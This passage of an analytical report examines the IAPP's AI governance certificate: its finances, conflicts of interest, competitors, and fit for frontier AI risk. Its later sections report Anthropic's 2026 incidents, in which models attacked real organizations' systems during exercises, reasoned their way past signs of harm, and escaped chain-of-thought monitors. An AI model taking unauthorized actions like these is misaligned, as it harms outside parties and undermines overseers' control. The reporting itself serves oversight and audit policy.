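| 2024 | 71.3 | 63.7 | AIGP exam goes on sale |

Program services brought in 89.4% of the IAPP's revenue in 2024. Income from these services more than tripled between 2016 and 2019, which fits the IAPP's account of a profession that grew with the GDPR. It also means the association benefited financially from the growth in demand it describes.

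These figures do not show what the IAPP earns from certification. Program services include conferences, which probably explains why the total fell by about 40% in 2020. The program descriptions in the IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 combine training and certification, list events and publications separately, and give no dollar amounts for any of them.

The IAPP's program revenue did not jump obviously because of the AIGP. It grew by about 11% in 2023 and 8% in 2024, the year the exam went on sale. If all of the roughly 4,000 people who had signed up for the training by March 2024 had bought an exam at the current member price of $649, they would have paid about $2.6 million, or 4% of 2024 program revenue. Course fees would add to this, but the AIGP was probably still a small part of the IAPP's business in its first year.

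### The conflict of interest

The IAPP defines what AI governance professionals should know, sells them training, and sets the exam. It also estimates that the world needs hundreds of thousands more of them. That estimate may turn out to be right, but the IAPP earns more if employers believe that the need is that large and that its certificate meets it.

The IAPP has mixed incentives in setting the exam's difficulty. An easier exam attracts more candidates, but a harder one sells more courses and retakes. Both incentives have limits, because employers will stop valuing an exam that is too easy and candidates will go elsewhere if it is too hard or arbitrary. Keeping the course writers separate from the exam writers protects the exam's secrecy, but the IAPP still receives the income from both products.

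Candidates also agree not to "create or contribute to certification efforts competitive with" the IAPP's for three years after taking the exam. This restriction is harder to justify, because the confidentiality agreement already protects the IAPP's obvious interest in stopping people from copying its questions. Read literally, the restriction could prevent someone who took the AIGP exam in 2025 from helping to design a better one before 2028. It is unclear whether the IAPP enforces it, or whether a court would.

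A reasonable defense of the fees is that the IAPP has to pay for test centers, trial questions, statistical analysis and yearly updates. Candidates can also prepare using the free outline without buying a course. The IAPP's program revenue in 2024 exceeded its total expenses by $3.6 million, or about 6%, which does not suggest extreme profits. Its overall surplus was larger, at $11.2 million, mainly because it also earned money from investments and asset sales.

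Other professions have similar arrangements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants develops the US accountancy exam and sells courses to accountants. But state boards issue and can revoke the licenses, so a public body controls who may practice. The AIGP has no equivalent outside authority.

### Competition and legal demand

Competition gives the IAPP some reason to keep its standards up and its prices down. Training Camp's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained* compares the AIGP with two ISACA credentials, one in AI security management and one in AI auditing. ISACA added a credential in AI governance in October 2026, which puts it in more direct competition with the IAPP. Groves and colleagues also name BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors as organizations that train AI auditors.

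Competition works less well when buyers can't judge quality. Employers may choose the name they recognize, and candidates may choose whichever certificate appears most often in job advertisements. The IAPP has an advantage on both counts because privacy teams already know it.

A legal requirement would increase demand much more, but no major AI law appears to require the AIGP or a similar certificate. Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, notes that the US Department of Defense does not list the AIGP among the qualifications for its cyber workforce.

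Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI. They must consider what staff already know and the context in which the system is used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and itself to encourage AI literacy. Neither version requires an exam or a certificate. The AIGP course could help a company's governance lead, but recruiters who use a hiring tool may learn more from a short session on how that tool makes mistakes.

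## Does this training prepare people for frontier AI risks?

A retailer buying a hiring tool needs to know whether the tool treats applicants fairly and complies with the law, which are questions of corporate AI risk management. If the vendor built the tool on one of the most capable AI models, the model's developer also has to answer questions of frontier AI safety, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

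| | Corporate AI risk management | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Privacy, legal, risk, product and engineering staff | Researchers and engineers at AI developers, specialist evaluators, government institutes |
| Which harms does it target? | Discrimination, privacy and security failures, legal and financial losses | Severe harm from dangerous capabilities, misaligned behavior or loss of human control |
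| What evidence does it use? | Impact assessments, vendor documents, bias tests, complaints | Capability tests, experiments on model behavior, developers' internal data |
| Who can stop a system? | The organization using it, if someone there has the authority | Mainly the developer |

The fields overlap. A hospital that lets an AI agent update patient records could suffer from misaligned behavior, and a frontier developer has to follow privacy law. But a retailer that switches off its hiring tool ends only its own use of the underlying model. Other customers can keep using the model until the developer withdraws it, and no customer can stop the developer from training a more capable one.

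### Which privacy skills carry over?

In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, Troester-Falk sorts AI governance tasks into those that privacy staff should keep, learn, redirect to colleagues or buy from outside. Impact assessments, vendor reviews and documentation fall under "keep", because privacy staff have done this work for years.

Her example of something to learn is what happens when a person asks a company to delete their data. Privacy staff already know how to find the data and check which vendors hold it. But if a vendor has trained a model on the data, removing it may require retraining the model or using techniques that many vendors lack. Privacy staff don't have to design those techniques, but they do have to ask what deletion means for that system and how the vendor could demonstrate it.

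Troester-Falk would assign bias testing to data scientists, simulated attacks to the security team, and controls on AI agents to engineers. High-risk systems may also need outside red teams or auditors. She warns that in many companies the right technical team is overloaded or does not exist, so privacy staff end up with the work.

Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, is more reassuring in another opinion piece for the IAPP. She has never used the programming language Python, and she argues that most AI governance work is "not about algorithms" but about purpose, accountability and harm to people. She accepts that someone has to validate fairness measures and notice when a model's performance drifts, but tells her privacy colleagues that this person "might not be you."

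This division of labor works if a company can find someone who can do the technical part. In frontier safety, researchers are still developing the methods, particularly for predicting how a model will behave outside a test. The word "alignment" can also mislead, since Troester-Falk writes about monitoring systems for "alignment with applicable law", while frontier researchers use the word to mean whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

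### Frontier topics on the AIGP exam

Version 2.1 of the Body of Knowledge includes topics that matter for frontier safety, such as misalignment with objectives, red teaming, general-purpose models, agentic architectures (designs that let AI systems carry out tasks with some independence) and deactivating a system.

Each of these can mean something quite ordinary. At the retailer, misalignment could mean that the hiring tool gives higher scores to applicants with an unbroken work history when the company wanted good salespeople. A red team might try to get a weak application shortlisted by adding hidden text, and deactivating the tool would mean that recruiters had to review every application themselves. At a frontier developer, misalignment could mean that a model keeps acting despite signs that it is causing harm, and deactivation could mean cutting off an agent that has already reached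 outside systems. A candidate could understand all five topics well enough to work at the retailer without knowing how to test a frontier model.

The number of questions on a topic gives a rough idea of its emphasis. The rules for general-purpose models are one of six indicators, or specific points of knowledge, in a competency that gets 6–8 questions. If the IAPP spread those questions evenly, a candidate would see one or perhaps two on these rules, out of 85 scored questions.

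This is an inference, because the outline does not divide the questions within a competency. It also measures only the exam's emphasis, not how much candidates learn. Red teaming and agents could come up elsewhere in the exam, and a course can spend longer on a subject than the exam does.

The outline also predates much of the current debate. It took effect several months before AI developers began disclosing that their models had broken into real systems during tests. This timing illustrates Groves and colleagues' warning that certificates can go out of date.

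### What went wrong in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

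Ordinary controls could have dealt with that error. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could target. A good vendor reviewer might have required a written scope for each exercise and asked who checked the isolation.

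Record-keeping mattered too. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts because it had not identified every test with internet access. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It has also set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

Security specialists drew a similar lesson from the first disclosure, saying that organizations needed tighter operational controls (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*).

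But isolation would only have kept the models away from real targets, without changing their readiness to attack. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, it said this claim was too strong to base only on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning.

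Anthropic based this partly on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned it most. Researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

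Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear written scope might have helped in that case.

Better procedures might have helped less with Mythos 5. In a simulated version of its exercise, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause.

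The assessment also shows that an existing safeguard can fail. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including new monitors that block actions as they happen. A reviewer who only confirmed that the company had a monitoring system would not have learned which kind worked.

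Developers cannot always isolate a model, because many useful AI agents need the internet. They have to be able to trust how a model behaves once it is connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too. AIGP training could help a manager ask whether a connected model can be trusted, but answering that question takes alignment research.

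### Could certified staff create false confidence?

If companies hire as many AI governance staff as the IAPP expects them to need, executives or lawmakers might take the size of the workforce as a sign that frontier risks are under control, even though very few of the staff would work on those risks.

This argument extends Edelman and Waldman's theory of symbolic compliance to frontier risk. No prominent critic appears to have made it outright about the AIGP. There is no obvious example of a regulator treating AIGP certificates as evidence that a frontier model is safe, so the danger is hypothetical for now.

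The IAPP has a good answer to the narrower complaint that its exam covers little frontier safety. Most organizations deploy AI models rather than train them, and the IAPP says the AIGP teaches core knowledge, not every niche. A hospital choosing transcription software has more use for someone who can review the vendor's contract than someone who can test a model for sabotage. But this answer depends on employers and lawmakers understanding the certificate's limits, which the title "Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional" does not indicate.

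### Licensing AI engineers instead

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) proposed professionalizing the people who build AI. Writing for Lawfare shortly after a leadership crisis at OpenAI, she argued that the limits of voluntary self-governance had become clear and that companies would probably sacrifice safety for commercial goals.

Under Sharma's plan, the law would require AI engineers to hold a license, and an expert body would set the qualifications and write codes of conduct. As in the Irish proposal for an AI Architect, engineers could lose their licenses for misconduct and face malpractice suits. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance.

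An engineer whose manager wanted to skip a safety check could then refuse and cite the professional standard. A company that forced the engineer to ignore the standard would risk liability. This would give authority to people who understand the technology. Sharma's proposal would also cover more people than the Irish one, since it would license the engineers who build a system as well as whoever approves it.

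Sharma answers the objection that AI has no settled standards by noting that older professions began with crude minimum rules and refined them over time. She adds that AI already has some methods for testing for bias and finding weaknesses. Her reply is weaker for misalignment because she would judge engineers by their profession's customary practice, and Anthropic's normal testing did not reveal how Mythos 5 would behave. An engineer who followed the best available methods might have committed no malpractice, and the incident could still have happened.

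### Who is qualified to audit a frontier developer?

Commitments made by six companies in December 2026 make this a practical question. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests.

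Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The list of commitments also sets no qualifications for the auditors or the internal teams. A company could meet the deadline by hiring people with AIGP certificates, or people with no relevant training.

Some of the companies have set a higher standard for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including the ways tests can go wrong, and should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

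OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the assessors good choices but says the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access and skill such an audit needs. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

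METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Progress that used to take a year would take about 11 months at the low end and about four months at the high end. An auditor has to understand what the benchmarks measure to judge which figure is more believable.

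METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. An auditor who only checked that the report was complete could not have reached that view.

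Even METR did not see everything, and the public saw much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could report this only because its agreement gave it the right to disclose redactions. Privacy and legal staff know how to negotiate such terms, so they can contribute to frontier audits even if they can't run the tests.

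The IAPP is following these developments closely. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs its Washington office, says in his 4 December 2026 column, *A view from DC*, that lawmakers are moving from checking individual models to overseeing how fast AI improves. He discusses METR's warning that AI could progress too fast for people to understand and respond to, and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors. He notes that this term is still loosely defined.

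He also describes several proposed safeguards. A bill in the House of Representatives would require companies to report quarterly on how far they have automated their research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, with the power to block a model. A report ordered by California's governor would give a role to the state's newly regulated AI auditors.

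The column would help a lawyer or policy adviser prepare an AI company for new rules. If the House bill passed, governance staff could collect the figures for its quarterly reports and make sure they arrived on time. Checking whether the figures were correct would require people with METR's skills and at least as much access to the company's data.
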